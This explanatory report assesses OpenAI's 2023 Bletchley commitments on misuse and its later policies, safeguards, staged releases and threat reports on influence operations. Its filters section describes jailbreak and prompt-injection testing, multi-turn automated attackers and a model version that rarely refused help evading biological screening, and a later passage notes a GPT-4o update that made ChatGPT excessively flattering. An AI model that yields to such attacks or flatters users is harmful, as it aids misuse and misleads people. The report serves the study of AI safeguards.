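# OpenAI's 2023 Bletchley commitments on preventing and monitoring misuse

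## What the UK asked for and what OpenAI promised

On 1 and 2 November 2023 the British government held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park to discuss frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The chair's statement put attendance at about 150 people (UK Government, 2023). According to *AI Safety Summit 2023* (UK Government, 2023), a set of summaries by the roundtable chairs, the first roundtable dealt with misuse. Misuse here means a person deliberately using a model for harm or crime, as distinct from the model itself misbehaving.

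Some weeks before the summit, the Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked the leading developers to publish their safety policies. OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, was one of six that had done so by 27 October, as the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* records. The others were Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and Inflection joined them later. The request covered nine areas:

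- deciding when a more capable model needs stronger safeguards ("responsible capability scaling")
- testing models
- sharing information about them
- securing them against theft
- taking reports of vulnerabilities
- labelling AI-made material
- researching risks
- preventing and monitoring misuse
- controlling training data

On the same day, the UK Government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), its own account of good practice in the nine areas. Neither the request nor this paper was binding. The government called the paper a "potential menu" and wrote that it "should not be read as government policy that must be enacted".

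Six of the nine areas repeated pledges that OpenAI and other companies had made to the White House in July 2023. Capability scaling was a separate area. The UK government suggested two further areas, misuse and training data, because it thought managing the risks would probably take more than the companies had already promised.

### The six practices

The government wrote its misuse chapter for models that companies offer through an API, a connection that lets customers send requests to a model running on the company's own computers. This lets the company see how people use the model and change or withdraw it. A company that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) gives up most of that control. OpenAI told the government that it offers its most powerful models as services, so all six practices apply to it.

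1. Find, monitor and report patterns of misuse. A company should learn how people abuse its own models and its competitors', since phishing with a rival's model is a warning about its own. It should publish the broad patterns, with figures such as the rate of harmful inputs filtered or the number of users banned. It should also settle how long to keep usage logs. Investigators of a severe case may need logs several months old, but long retention costs users privacy.
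2. Filter inputs and outputs. One filter stops a harmful request, such as a request for advice on building a weapon, before the model processes it. Another stops a harmful answer before it reaches the user. Companies should compare several ways of building filters and train them on known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round safeguards. They should also guard the filters, because a classifier that scores aggression could help someone train a more aggressive model.
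3. Train models to avoid harmful outputs. The methods include further training on human or AI feedback and standing instructions to ignore harmful requests. In another method, rejection sampling, the model drafts several answers, a scorer rates how harmful each one is, and the user sees only the least harmful.
4. Restrict suspicious users. If a filter blocks someone several times in quick succession, the company might warn them, investigate, slow their access, tighten their filters or ban them. It should explain its rules and hear appeals. Identity checks, stricter where the risk is higher, would keep a banned user from simply opening a new account. The company should also have a protocol for telling the authorities about a user, including on its own initiative when it suspects that someone may be attempting grave harm. The government warned against shutting out safety researchers, or people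 looking for help with self-harm.
5. Prepare to roll back or withdraw a model. The company needs the technical means to return to an earlier version or cut off access altogether, and should rehearse doing it. It should decide beforehand who approves the step, what kind of misuse justifies it and how fast it must happen, and should warn customers that it may come.
6. Keep testing the safeguards and their cost to users. Companies can hire people to attack the safeguards, audit random samples of logs, and combine automated with human review. They should also measure what the safeguards take from ordinary users, for instance by sampling blocked requests to see how many were harmless.

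The wording is soft throughout ("consider", "may involve"), and much of the list describes internal work that outsiders cannot see. The easiest items to check later are the few that would leave public traces: a published count of banned users, an appeals procedure, and a notice to customers that a model may be withdrawn.

### OpenAI's eight sentences

OpenAI (2023) dated its reply 26 October and called it an update for the summit. The passage on misuse is one paragraph of about 160 words, headed "Post-deployment monitoring for patterns of misuse". This heading is narrower than the government's, which put prevention first.

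In the first sentence, OpenAI wrote that it works hard to prevent foreseeable risks before deployment, but it did not describe how. In the second and third, it conceded that laboratory testing has limits and that nobody can predict every use or abuse of the technology. All three are lightly reworded from OpenAI's April 2023 blog post *Our approach to AI safety*.

In the fourth sentence, OpenAI calls the capacity to detect and address unforeseen risks quickly "a high priority" and a critical safeguard for frontier systems. The fifth covers internal measures to detect unexpected kinds of abuse, processes for responding to them, and the use of what the company learns to improve its usage policies (its published rules on what its products may not be used for), its safety systems and its models' outputs. In the sixth, the most specific, OpenAI says it investigates proactively, monitors, and checks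 incoming reports after releasing a system. In the seventh, it "aims" to make policy and technical changes, quickly and repeatedly, to fix the problems it finds.

The last sentence, "We are continuing to scale our operations and reduce response time," is the closest the passage comes to a promise, but it describes work already under way. OpenAI gave no current response time, target, staff numbers or date. Without these details, nobody could later show that OpenAI had broken the undertaking, and even OpenAI could not easily show that it had kept it. Calling the paragraph a commitment is generous, because most of it describes existing practice.

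The paragraph doesn't mention moderation tools or staged release, which means giving a model first to a few or vetted users and then to more as its risks become known. Accounts that credit OpenAI with promising these things at Bletchley are drawing on its other statements. In the April post, shortly after the sentences it reused for the summit, OpenAI wrote that it releases new systems gradually to "a steadily broadening group of people". An earlier post, *Language model safety and misuse*, cites GPT-3's initial private beta as an example, along with reviews of customers' intended uses and limits on how much they could send. OpenAI later quoted the April sentences again, in a comment to a US agency on open model weights, to argue for gradual release. The summit reply includes the point that laboratory testing cannot reveal everything, but not the case for gradual release that OpenAI usually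 based on it.

OpenAI had also been more concrete about enforcement in June. Its *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023), written for the same agency, described using both human reviewers and automated classifiers, programs that sort content and flag what may break OpenAI's rules. Users who kept sending forbidden prompts could get a warning, then a temporary suspension, and in severe cases a ban. The misuse paragraph in October left out these details, although they would have answered part of the second and fourth practices.

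The paragraph partly covers the first practice on the UK's list: OpenAI looks for misuse, but offered no public reporting or figures. It doesn't address the second, unless "safety systems" includes filters. For the third, OpenAI mentioned improving outputs, and said elsewhere in the reply that it trained GPT-4 to refuse malicious cybersecurity requests after outside experts had tested the model. The paragraph doesn't mention identity checks, appeals or telling the authorities. (The April post does mention one kind of referral: OpenAI reported known child abuse images uploaded to its image tools to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports.) Rolling back or withdrawing a model does not come up. On the sixth practice, OpenAI said it learns from the abuse it finds, but didn't discuss the safeguards' drawbacks for users.

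### A later edit

The copy of the reply in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, probably differs slightly from the text OpenAI published in October 2023. The AGORA copy refers throughout to a "Preparedness Framework", OpenAI's plan for tracking catastrophic risks. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, quoted several sentences of the reply as it read at the time, and they call the plan the "RDP", short for Risk-Informed Development Policy. OpenAI's companion post for the summit, *Frontier risk and preparedness*, still uses the old name in its main text. The first version of the framework (OpenAI, 2023) is dated 18 December, so the company most likely changed the reply around then or later.

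The edit seems to have changed only the name, since the sentences Mowshowitz quoted otherwise match the archived copy word for word. He did not quote the misuse paragraph, so there is no direct check on its October wording. But that paragraph does not contain the substituted name, and its opening matches a text from April 2023, so there is little reason to suspect that OpenAI rewrote it.

### First judgements

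Within days, researchers brought together by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge had scored the companies' replies. In *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues report that 15 reviewers compared six companies' policies with the 42 practices in the government's paper. A policy earned two points for meeting a practice, one for perhaps meeting it and none for failing, and at least two people checked each score.

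| Company | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 82% |
| Google DeepMind | 75% |
| Microsoft | 75% |
| OpenAI | 74% |
| Amazon | 58% |
| Meta | 48% |

OpenAI's 74% is 62 of 84 points, a C on the reviewers' scale. It lost most of its marks on capability scaling, because its Risk-Informed Development Policy did not yet exist. Only six of the 42 practices, worth 12 points, concern misuse, so the total is a poor guide to how OpenAI did on it. The reviewers singled out Meta, which releases its models' weights, for losing marks on misuse. They also found that none of the six companies, OpenAI included, met the practice on preparing for worst-case misuse, which includes rapid rollback and withdrawal. This is consistent with OpenAI's reply, which never mentions such preparation.

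The Leverhulme reviewers assessed the companies' documents, but two other readers doubted how much could be learned from documents. *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses*, by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the risk of human extinction from AI, covers all nine policy areas. Soares thought it reasonable to monitor for misuse but doubted that this would protect much against existential risks. He ranked OpenAI's policies second to Anthropic's, but would still have given every company an F. He thought what counted was "their actual behavior on the ground", and proposed that panels of independent actuaries estimate how much risk each company imposes on everyone else.

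Matthew Gray, who read the replies more closely for the same post, put OpenAI level with Anthropic. But he argued that unless a company quarrels with the question or writes something plainly foolish, "there isn't actually much to evaluate". One company offers at most $15,000 for a reported security flaw and another $20,000, and it is hard to say what that difference means. A serious assessment would have to look at each company's track record and its other statements. The misuse paragraph illustrates his point, since a company with a large investigations team and a company with a very small one could both have signed it truthfully. Mowshowitz, who also placed OpenAI second, made a similar complaint about OpenAI's plan for catastrophic risk. He wrote that it "does not commit them to anything", as it gives no numbers and does not say what would trigger which actions.

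### What OpenAI reported in 2025

In February 2025, shortly before the next summit in Paris, OpenAI published its own account of its progress in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*. The update covers the promises made at Bletchley and the further safety commitments that companies agreed to at the Seoul summit in May 2024.

On misuse, it is more specific than the 2023 reply. OpenAI wrote that its platform safety teams set the usage policies, monitor use of the models, take enforcement action and pass what they learn to the teams that build safeguards. It pointed to four public reports on malicious users during 2024 and to a new moderation model that checks both text and images in several languages. It also said it shares intelligence about threats with governments, civil society and other companies. Compared with the 2023 paragraph, which offered no public reporting,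 this is real progress on the first practice on the UK's list and some progress on the second.

OpenAI's one forward-looking sentence from 2023 was about response time, but the update did not say whether that time had fallen or give before-and-after figures. It also did not include a count of banned users, an appeals procedure or a plan for withdrawing a model already in use. It did describe rules for holding a model back before release. OpenAI could deploy a model only if its risk after safeguards scored "medium" or lower, and a board committee could delay a launch. The fifth UK practice, however, concerns what happens after release.

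Outside researchers have more strictly tested a related set of promises, the White House pledges of July 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on what each had made public by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 (83.3%), against an average of 53%.

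That is a good result, but none of the 30 indicators covers whether a company monitors or blocks harmful use after release. This supports the UK government's view that misuse went beyond the July pledges. The closest indicator is "Empower trust and safety teams", which refers to the staff who deal with abusive users, and it is one of the five that OpenAI missed. To earn the point, a company had to identify such a team publicly and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to act, as Google and Inflection did. A zero means only that the researchers found too little public evidence, so OpenAI may well have had such a team and not documented it.

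Wang and colleagues regard that uncertainty as a flaw in the pledges themselves. Companies made public promises, and nobody set up a way to find out what they then did. The researchers recommend precise wording and disclosures that outsiders can verify, such as a report six months after the pledge in which the company explains what it did on each item and whether the pledge changed its behaviour. OpenAI published its update fifteen months after its Bletchley reply and organised it by theme rather than by the government's nine areas or the six practices on misuse.

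## Preventing misuse: rules, filters and staged release

### Usage policies

Before using OpenAI's products, everyone agrees to follow its usage policies. These policies show honest customers where the limits are and give OpenAI grounds to cut off people who ignore them, but they won't stop a determined criminal.

OpenAI used to check applications in advance. Developers had to register them until November 2022, when the company switched to a mix of automated and manual monitoring, according to the changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026). Later versions of the policies have mostly kept the approach of publishing rules and watching for people who break them.

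The most disputed rewrite came ten weeks after the Bletchley summit. Until 10 January 2024, the policies banned activity with a high risk of physical harm and named "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The Intercept (2024) reported that OpenAI had quietly deleted "military and warfare". The new text forbade using the service to harm oneself or others, and kept weapons development as an example. According to The Decoder, OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix said the company wanted universal principles that are easy to remember and apply, but would not say whether the ban on harming others ruled out military use in general. The changelog describes the rewrite as making the policies clearer, although they became less clear on military use.

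OpenAI has since dealt with military use through contracts and approvals. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes wording added to OpenAI's Pentagon contract in March 2026 that rules out domestic surveillance of people in the United States. Intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. In July, OpenAI published principles for national security work, arguing that accountable democratic institutions should decide how governments use AI.

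The usage policies in force since 20 November 2026 incorporate those principles. They forbid national security, intelligence and law enforcement uses that OpenAI has not reviewed and approved. Approved customers must keep human judgement over high-stakes decisions, including the use of force. The policies still forbid developing, procuring or using weapons, but OpenAI may grant chosen partners exceptions to its restrictions case by case. In effect, a licensing system has replaced a flat ban, and the policies do not require OpenAI to publish the exceptions it grants.

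The other rewrites were less dramatic. In January 2025 OpenAI clarified prohibitions under applicable laws, and in October 2025 it adopted one set of rules for all its products. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) also presents much of the latest version as clarification, but at least one change seems to go further. OpenAI's *Usage Policies* (2025) restricted automating high-stakes "decisions" without human review in fields such as housing, credit and medicine. The new text restricts "actions", including transactions and submissions, which suits AI agents that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Services that resell direct access to OpenAI's models now need its approval, partly restoring the checks it dropped in 2022.

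The UK government had warned companies against shutting out safety researchers, but OpenAI's policies forbid "unsolicited safety testing". OpenAI could therefore ban a researcher who probes its safeguards without permission.

### Persuasion after April 2025

To prevent misuse of its models for persuasion, OpenAI now relies on rules and monitoring instead of a formal risk test before release. In February 2025, OpenAI still listed persuasion among the risks it scored under its Preparedness Framework, its plan for catastrophic risks. Version 2, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dropped persuasion on 15 April. The categories OpenAI now tracks before release are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

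OpenAI's reason was that persuasion does not meet its criteria for tracking. A tracked risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A harm counts as severe only if it kills or badly injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI added that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's accompanying announcement, lists the substitutes: the Model Spec (its document on how its models should behave), limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

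The objection is that investigations usually begin after a campaign has started. A test before release could show that a new model is much more persuasive than the last one in time to strengthen its safeguards. The definition of severity also makes persuasion less likely to count as severe, since a campaign that swings an election may kill nobody.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 account of how it meets new legal duties, argues that monitoring after release addresses many of the risks from influence operations better than testing a model beforehand. This is reasonable, because an operation needs accounts and an audience as well as convincing text, and a laboratory test measures only the text. The argument is weaker for fraud or manipulation in a private conversation, where the model's words may cause most of the harm.

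### Filters and refusals

Automatic filters can check each request a user sends. A classifier gives the text or image a score for each forbidden category, typically between 0 and 1, and a higher score means a more likely match. Whoever runs the filter chooses a threshold. If the threshold for violence is 0.8, a request that scores 0.3 goes through, while the system may block one that scores 0.9 or send it to a human reviewer. Filters can also check the model's answer in the same way. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also stops more innocent ones.

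OpenAI offers developers a classifier of this kind for free. The version it introduced in autumn 2024 is built on its GPT-4o model. Developers receive the scores and decide what to do with them, so the protection depends partly on their choices.

OpenAI runs its own filters for the gravest risks. When it released the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, it added a separate monitor to detect prompts about biological and chemical threats and have the models decline them. Testers spent about 1,000 hours collecting dangerous conversations. OpenAI then simulated the monitor's blocking, and the models declined 98.7% of the risky prompts.

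OpenAI acknowledged in the models' system card (the safety report it publishes with a release) that this test did not cover users who try again after a refusal. If each attempt had an independent 1.3% chance of success, someone who made 53 attempts would have about an even chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because people get better at evading the safeguards as they learn from refusals, but are also more likely to be noticed as they keep trying.

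OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on 3 September 2026, describes tests against automated attackers that read the model's answers and adjust their approach over several turns. If an attacker gets ten attempts, Astra must resist all ten to pass. OpenAI reported that Astra did better than earlier models, even though the company had excluded these attackers from Astra's training.

OpenAI also reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship model earlier that summer. Some of the gain may come from the choice of prompts. OpenAI explains in the system card that its fixed set of attacks was designed to break earlier models, so those models were bound to score worse.

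According to the card, Astra also resisted 99.99% of attempts by users to override instructions from OpenAI or a developer. Its success rate against malicious instructions planted in material it reads while working was 99.79%, up from 96.23%.

OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests on the model alone, without the classifiers that protect the public version, so the full system should be harder to misuse than the scores suggest. The test prompts are also much more difficult than ordinary requests, so the scores can't be used to work out how often misuse succeeds in practice. They are best used to compare models.

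Outside testers have examined the layers separately. SecureBio, an American biosecurity organisation, found that without the outer safeguards GPT-5.6 Sol occasionally gave potentially hazardous information, such as analysis of the pandemic potential of viral mutations. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* also describes its benchmark, which mixes harmless, ambiguous and high-risk biology questions, so a model that refuses everything would score badly. The best systems combine the model's own refusals with outer filters and refuse more than 90% of the high-risk questions.

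SecureBio found a regression in a later test, after OpenAI gave it access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, about three weeks before release. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version with the biological classifiers switched off rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. GPT-6 Astra had refused such requests more readily under similar conditions. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in that test. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout. This is some of the better evidence for using several layers of safeguards, because the others still blocked the requests when one was failing. It also shows that a newer model does not automatically refuse more reliably than its predecessor.

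OpenAI has paid some attention to the downsides of its safeguards for ordinary users, which companies should measure under the UK's sixth practice. It reported that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and refused fewer harmless ones. Astra applies a stricter standard to accounts that OpenAI has flagged as potentially high-risk, refusing a wider range of requests that could be used for good or harm.

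### Staged release and vetted access

The argument for gradual release is based on the limits of laboratory testing, which OpenAI conceded in 2023. If a company first releases a model to a small group, unexpected abuse does less damage, and the company can fix the weakness before more people get access.

A security engineer looking for a flaw to repair and a criminal looking for one to exploit may send identical requests. A filter that checks only the text cannot distinguish them, so the company has to vet the users. In its 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI calls this "trust-based access". Its examples include identity checks, established customer relationships, limits on how much a user can send, and special rules for sensitive capabilities. The identity checks should also be strong enough to stop a banned user from opening new accounts at scale, which is close to the UK's fourth practice,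 one that OpenAI's 2023 reply did not address. OpenAI describes the whole list as illustrative, not as a checklist for any given launch.

The framework sets a firmer condition for release. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a model that reaches the "High" level in biology or cybersecurity, meaning that the model significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends whether the safeguards suffice. Company leaders decide, and can do so without the group, but the board of directors may reverse their decision. OpenAI may also relax its requirements if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It would have to announce the change, show that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

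These rules have mattered more as the models have improved. In March, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) introduced the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cybersecurity capability. In June, OpenAI limited the initial release of the GPT-5.6 family to a preview. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the US government requested the limited preview, and OpenAI told the government which trusted partners were taking part. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) followed thirteen days later and treated all three models in the family as High in both biology and cybersecurity. That left little time to discover unexpected abuse, especially among partners chosen because they were trustworthy.

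OpenAI restricts access to some specialised models for longer. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published on 30 October, lists trust-based access among the safeguards for a model built for life-science research. The November usage policies set general terms for letting partners do what the rules otherwise forbid. OpenAI considers the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments to comply. It may require written terms, and each approval covers only that partner, use and conditions.

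GPT-6 Astra, the hardest case so far, was the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance at each step. Under the April 2025 framework, OpenAI had to halt development at this level until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI reported that it tightened internal isolation and monitoring and paused work that did not comply. It then released Astra broadly, relying mainly on refusals, filters and monitoring, and less on limiting the number of users.

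There is little direct evidence that gradual release prevents misuse. A convincing test would have to compare abuse after a staged launch with abuse after an immediate launch of the same system, and no company is likely to run that experiment. The reasoning behind gradual release is sound, but a stage helps only if it lasts long enough for problems to appear.

### Models that OpenAI cannot recall

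In May 2024 OpenAI (2024) named policy enforcement as an advantage of offering its models as services. In August 2025 it departed from this approach by releasing two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. OpenAI cannot see what those users ask, add a filter, ban anyone or take the models back.

Its main protection was therefore a judgement made before release. Under the Preparedness Framework, releasing a model's weights can require a fresh assessment, and the tests should allow for attackers who train the model further. OpenAI did this with the larger model by training versions to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. It concluded that even these stayed below the High level.

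That was the right kind of test because it didn't rely on the model's refusals surviving. But under the framework, any single test like this counts only as a lower bound on what a model can do, since people keep finding better ways to use models. If OpenAI underestimates a hosted model, it can add safeguards later, but it can't do that with gpt-oss.

### Withdrawing a model

In April 2025, OpenAI showed that it could roll back a hosted model used by millions of people. An update to GPT-4o had made ChatGPT excessively flattering and agreeable, and OpenAI returned users to an earlier version within days of releasing it. The company did this to correct a fault in the model's behaviour, not to stop misuse.

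The UK's fifth practice also asked companies to set the terms of a withdrawal in advance. Neither the Preparedness Framework nor the Frontier Governance Framework contains such a plan. The first commits OpenAI to reviewing its safeguards if there is reasonable evidence that they are failing. The second refers to an internal AI Safety Incident Response Plan, under which staff assess an incident's severity, investigate it and contain the harm. That plan may well cover withdrawals, but the published summary doesn't mention them.

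OpenAI seems to have moved away from the UK's advice on rehearsals. The changelog to the 2025 Preparedness Framework records a decision to "deprioritize safety drills" in favour of continuous attacks on OpenAI's own safeguards. These attacks can reveal a weak filter, but they don't show whether the company could agree to withdraw a popular and profitable model at short notice.

### What the law now requires

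These measures were all voluntary when OpenAI replied to the UK government in 2023, but some are now mandatory. The Frontier Governance Framework sets out how OpenAI meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding.

California's law mainly requires disclosure. OpenAI must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, issue a report with each new frontier model and tell the authorities about critical safety incidents. Each report must include any general restrictions on the model's use, but the law largely lets OpenAI decide what those restrictions are.

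The EU code goes further in regulating the safeguards themselves. Signatories must reduce serious risks to a level they can justify as acceptable. The code gives filtering and staged access as examples of how to do this but does not require either for every model. It also expects signatories to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, where necessary, if its risks become unacceptable. This is the closest either text comes to the UK's fifth practice, and OpenAI's framework adds little about how the company would do this. OpenAI does commit to considering every six months whether the risk reports on its most capable models need updating, and to reassessing the framework at least once a year.

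The code has also reintroduced persuasion, under the name "harmful manipulation". OpenAI's framework has three risk tiers each for cyberattacks; biological, chemical and nuclear threats; and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to that risk "exploratory".

Both sets of duties target very large harms. The main example in OpenAI's framework is a model that materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. A phishing campaign or a romance scam would normally fall far below that, and neither text requires much for such smaller-scale misuse beyond what OpenAI chooses to do.

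## Finding and reporting malicious use

The law requires so little on scams and propaganda that the best evidence of how OpenAI handles them is its threat reports, which describe malicious users it has found and banned. It published the first in February 2024. Most cases are frauds, hacking or covert influence operations (organised attempts to sway opinion while hiding who is behind them).

### How an investigation runs

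Some investigations begin with a tip from another company. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a case that began with a lead from Meta and ended with OpenAI banning a probably Russian account used to write articles about African politics. Other investigations grow out of a smaller inquiry. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how staff looking into AI-generated social media posts found that the posts promoted a dubious research institute.

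A single prompt rarely shows that a user is malicious. In another of the February cases, users asked for emails inviting American state officials and policy analysts to paid consultations, and for help installing a face-swapping program. OpenAI conceded that such requests can look like ordinary recruitment, but the users' pattern of behavior made these requests suspicious. The users posed as a Hong Kong consultancy but wrote in the simplified characters of mainland China, kept mainland office hours and hid their location with VPNs. They also asked where federal offices were and tried to move every recipient onto a video call.

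Investigators also search the internet for text that the accounts generated. An exact match ties a ChatGPT user to particular social media accounts, which may lead to others. One operation wrote articles for Facebook pages posing as Argentine news outlets, but Facebook's page information showed that people in Uruguay, Armenia and Pakistan ran them. At least one published article was almost identical to ChatGPT's version, except that someone had removed the em dashes.

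OpenAI often names a country of origin, usually qualified with "likely" or "very likely", and less often names an organisation. Language and office hours are suggestive evidence of origin, but a careful operator could fake them. Users sometimes reveal what they do, as when a few workers in a Cambodian scam network asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer".

After banning the accounts, OpenAI may share what it knows. Brandt recounts in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that Meta acted against related activity on Facebook and Instagram after reviewing OpenAI's information on the research institute. OpenAI also told the authorities about both of its October 2026 cases, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Publishing findings also helps other investigators.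 In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025), OpenAI says Anthropic's published findings let it link a newly exposed operation to one it had disrupted the year before.

Operators sometimes return after OpenAI bans them. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes the return of a Russian operation that the company had exposed a year earlier. This time the operators were also using other companies' AI tools to make videos.

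### What OpenAI can and cannot see

OpenAI can see what users type or upload and what its models answer, but it cannot see what users do with the answers unless the results appear in public. It also cannot see what they do with another company's model.

In one of the February cases, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT in mid-October 2025 to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. The model refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI then found one of the campaign's hashtags on several platforms, attached to memes that hardly anyone had viewed. OpenAI apparently learned of the launch only because the user came back to ChatGPT.

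Much of the evidence on impact therefore comes from what the operators themselves wrote. The Cambodian network's messages suggested that it was working on hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify either figure, and people reporting to a boss have reason to exaggerate.

### The series so far

| Date | Cases | Main finding |
| --- | --- | --- |
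| February 2024 | Five state-linked hacking groups | The models gave only limited help with hacking |
| May 2024 | Five influence operations | Little real audience |
| August 2024 | One Iranian influence operation, partly about the US election | Little engagement |
| October 2024 | More than 20 hacking and influence operations since January | No breakthrough in malware or in building audiences |
| February 2025 | Surveillance, fraud, influence and hacking | Misuse included work on tools for monitoring social media |
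| June 2025 | Ten, four of them probably Chinese: influence, hacking, scams and fake job applicants | AI mainly sped up existing work |
| October 2025 | Hacking, fraud, influence and surveillance; running total passes 40 networks | Attackers add AI to old methods and move between models |
| February 2026 | Eight case studies: scams, influence and a suspected attempt to recruit American officials | Distribution mattered more than AI-written text |
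| June 2026 | Two Chinese influence operations | No meaningful spread |
| August 2026 | One Russian influence operation | Small audience, elaborate false front |
| October 2026 | One Russian and one Iranian influence operation | Stories placed in news outlets spread furthest |

The February 2026 report contains eight case studies, seven on specific operations and one on romance scams in general. By October 2026, OpenAI had exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years, about one a month.

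### Two cases on the Breakout Scale

OpenAI rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories for how far an operation spread beyond its own accounts.

| Category | How far the operation spread | OpenAI's examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | One platform, no breakout | "Tech and Tariffs" (China) |
| Two | Several platforms without breakout, or one platform with it | "Vague Focus" (China), low end |
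| Three | Real communities on several platforms | "Fish Food" (Russia), top end |
| Four | Mainstream media | "No Bell" (Russia), low end |
| Five | Politicians, celebrities or other prominent people | "Dark Clark" (Russia) |
| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | None so far |

The two Chinese operations of June 2026 belong near the bottom. In the "Data Center Bandwagon" campaign, users posing as Americans had ChatGPT write short comments and draw comic strips blaming AI data centres for higher electricity bills. Fake accounts posted the material on X beside links to genuine news stories. According to OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), the operators probably worked for a private Chinese company serving provincial governments.

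SlashGear's *OpenAI Claims Fake Social Media Accounts Make Americans Hate Data Centers* gives the data-centre campaign's rating as Category One, but OpenAI published that rating only for the companion operation, "Tech and Tariffs". For the data-centre campaign, OpenAI wrote that it found no evidence of "meaningful breakout". Category Two might fit slightly better, since OpenAI also said that the operators posted on several platforms, though almost nobody seems to have noticed the campaign.

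"Dark Clark" went much further. The operators, working from Russia, mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. They invented a woman named Mia Clark and used her to run a front called the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a platform for research on India's ties with the region. Its local staff apparently did not know they were working for Russians. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* (Lautman, 2026) notes that the centre published more than 60 articles, many containing original research.

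The Category Five rating comes from a different part of the operation. The operators claimed that in May 2026 they posed as education officials in Lima and told schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one school held such an event. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), after a Polish report on the event, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring Bandera's supporters from entry. A politician's reaction is enough to put an operation in Category Five, while an actual entry ban would have put this one in Category Six.

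The coverage and the politician's reaction are public, but the evidence that Russians started this chain of events comes largely from the operators' internal reports. OpenAI warned that the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with. The rating also measures how far a story spread, not how many people believed it.

### Does AI give attackers new abilities?

OpenAI has reached much the same conclusion since 2024, which is that AI speeds up attackers' old methods but doesn't give them new ones. Michigan Public (2024) quoted Ben Nimmo, an OpenAI investigator, saying that AI helps propagandists produce and translate more material but does not solve their main problem, getting people to see it.

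The contrast between the two cases supports Nimmo on that point. The data-centre campaign used ChatGPT to write its propaganda and reached almost nobody. "Dark Clark" used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for superiors, though it also generated some fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. It reached further than any earlier operation OpenAI had caught. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that at least some of its false claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

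"Fish Food" offers a cleaner comparison because the posts came from the same prompt. A user had ChatGPT write seven tweets at once, and OpenAI found six of them on X. The most popular had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least popular had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers.

But reach is not the same as ability, and the two operations had different staff, budgets and aims. Neither case shows what the operators could have done without AI.

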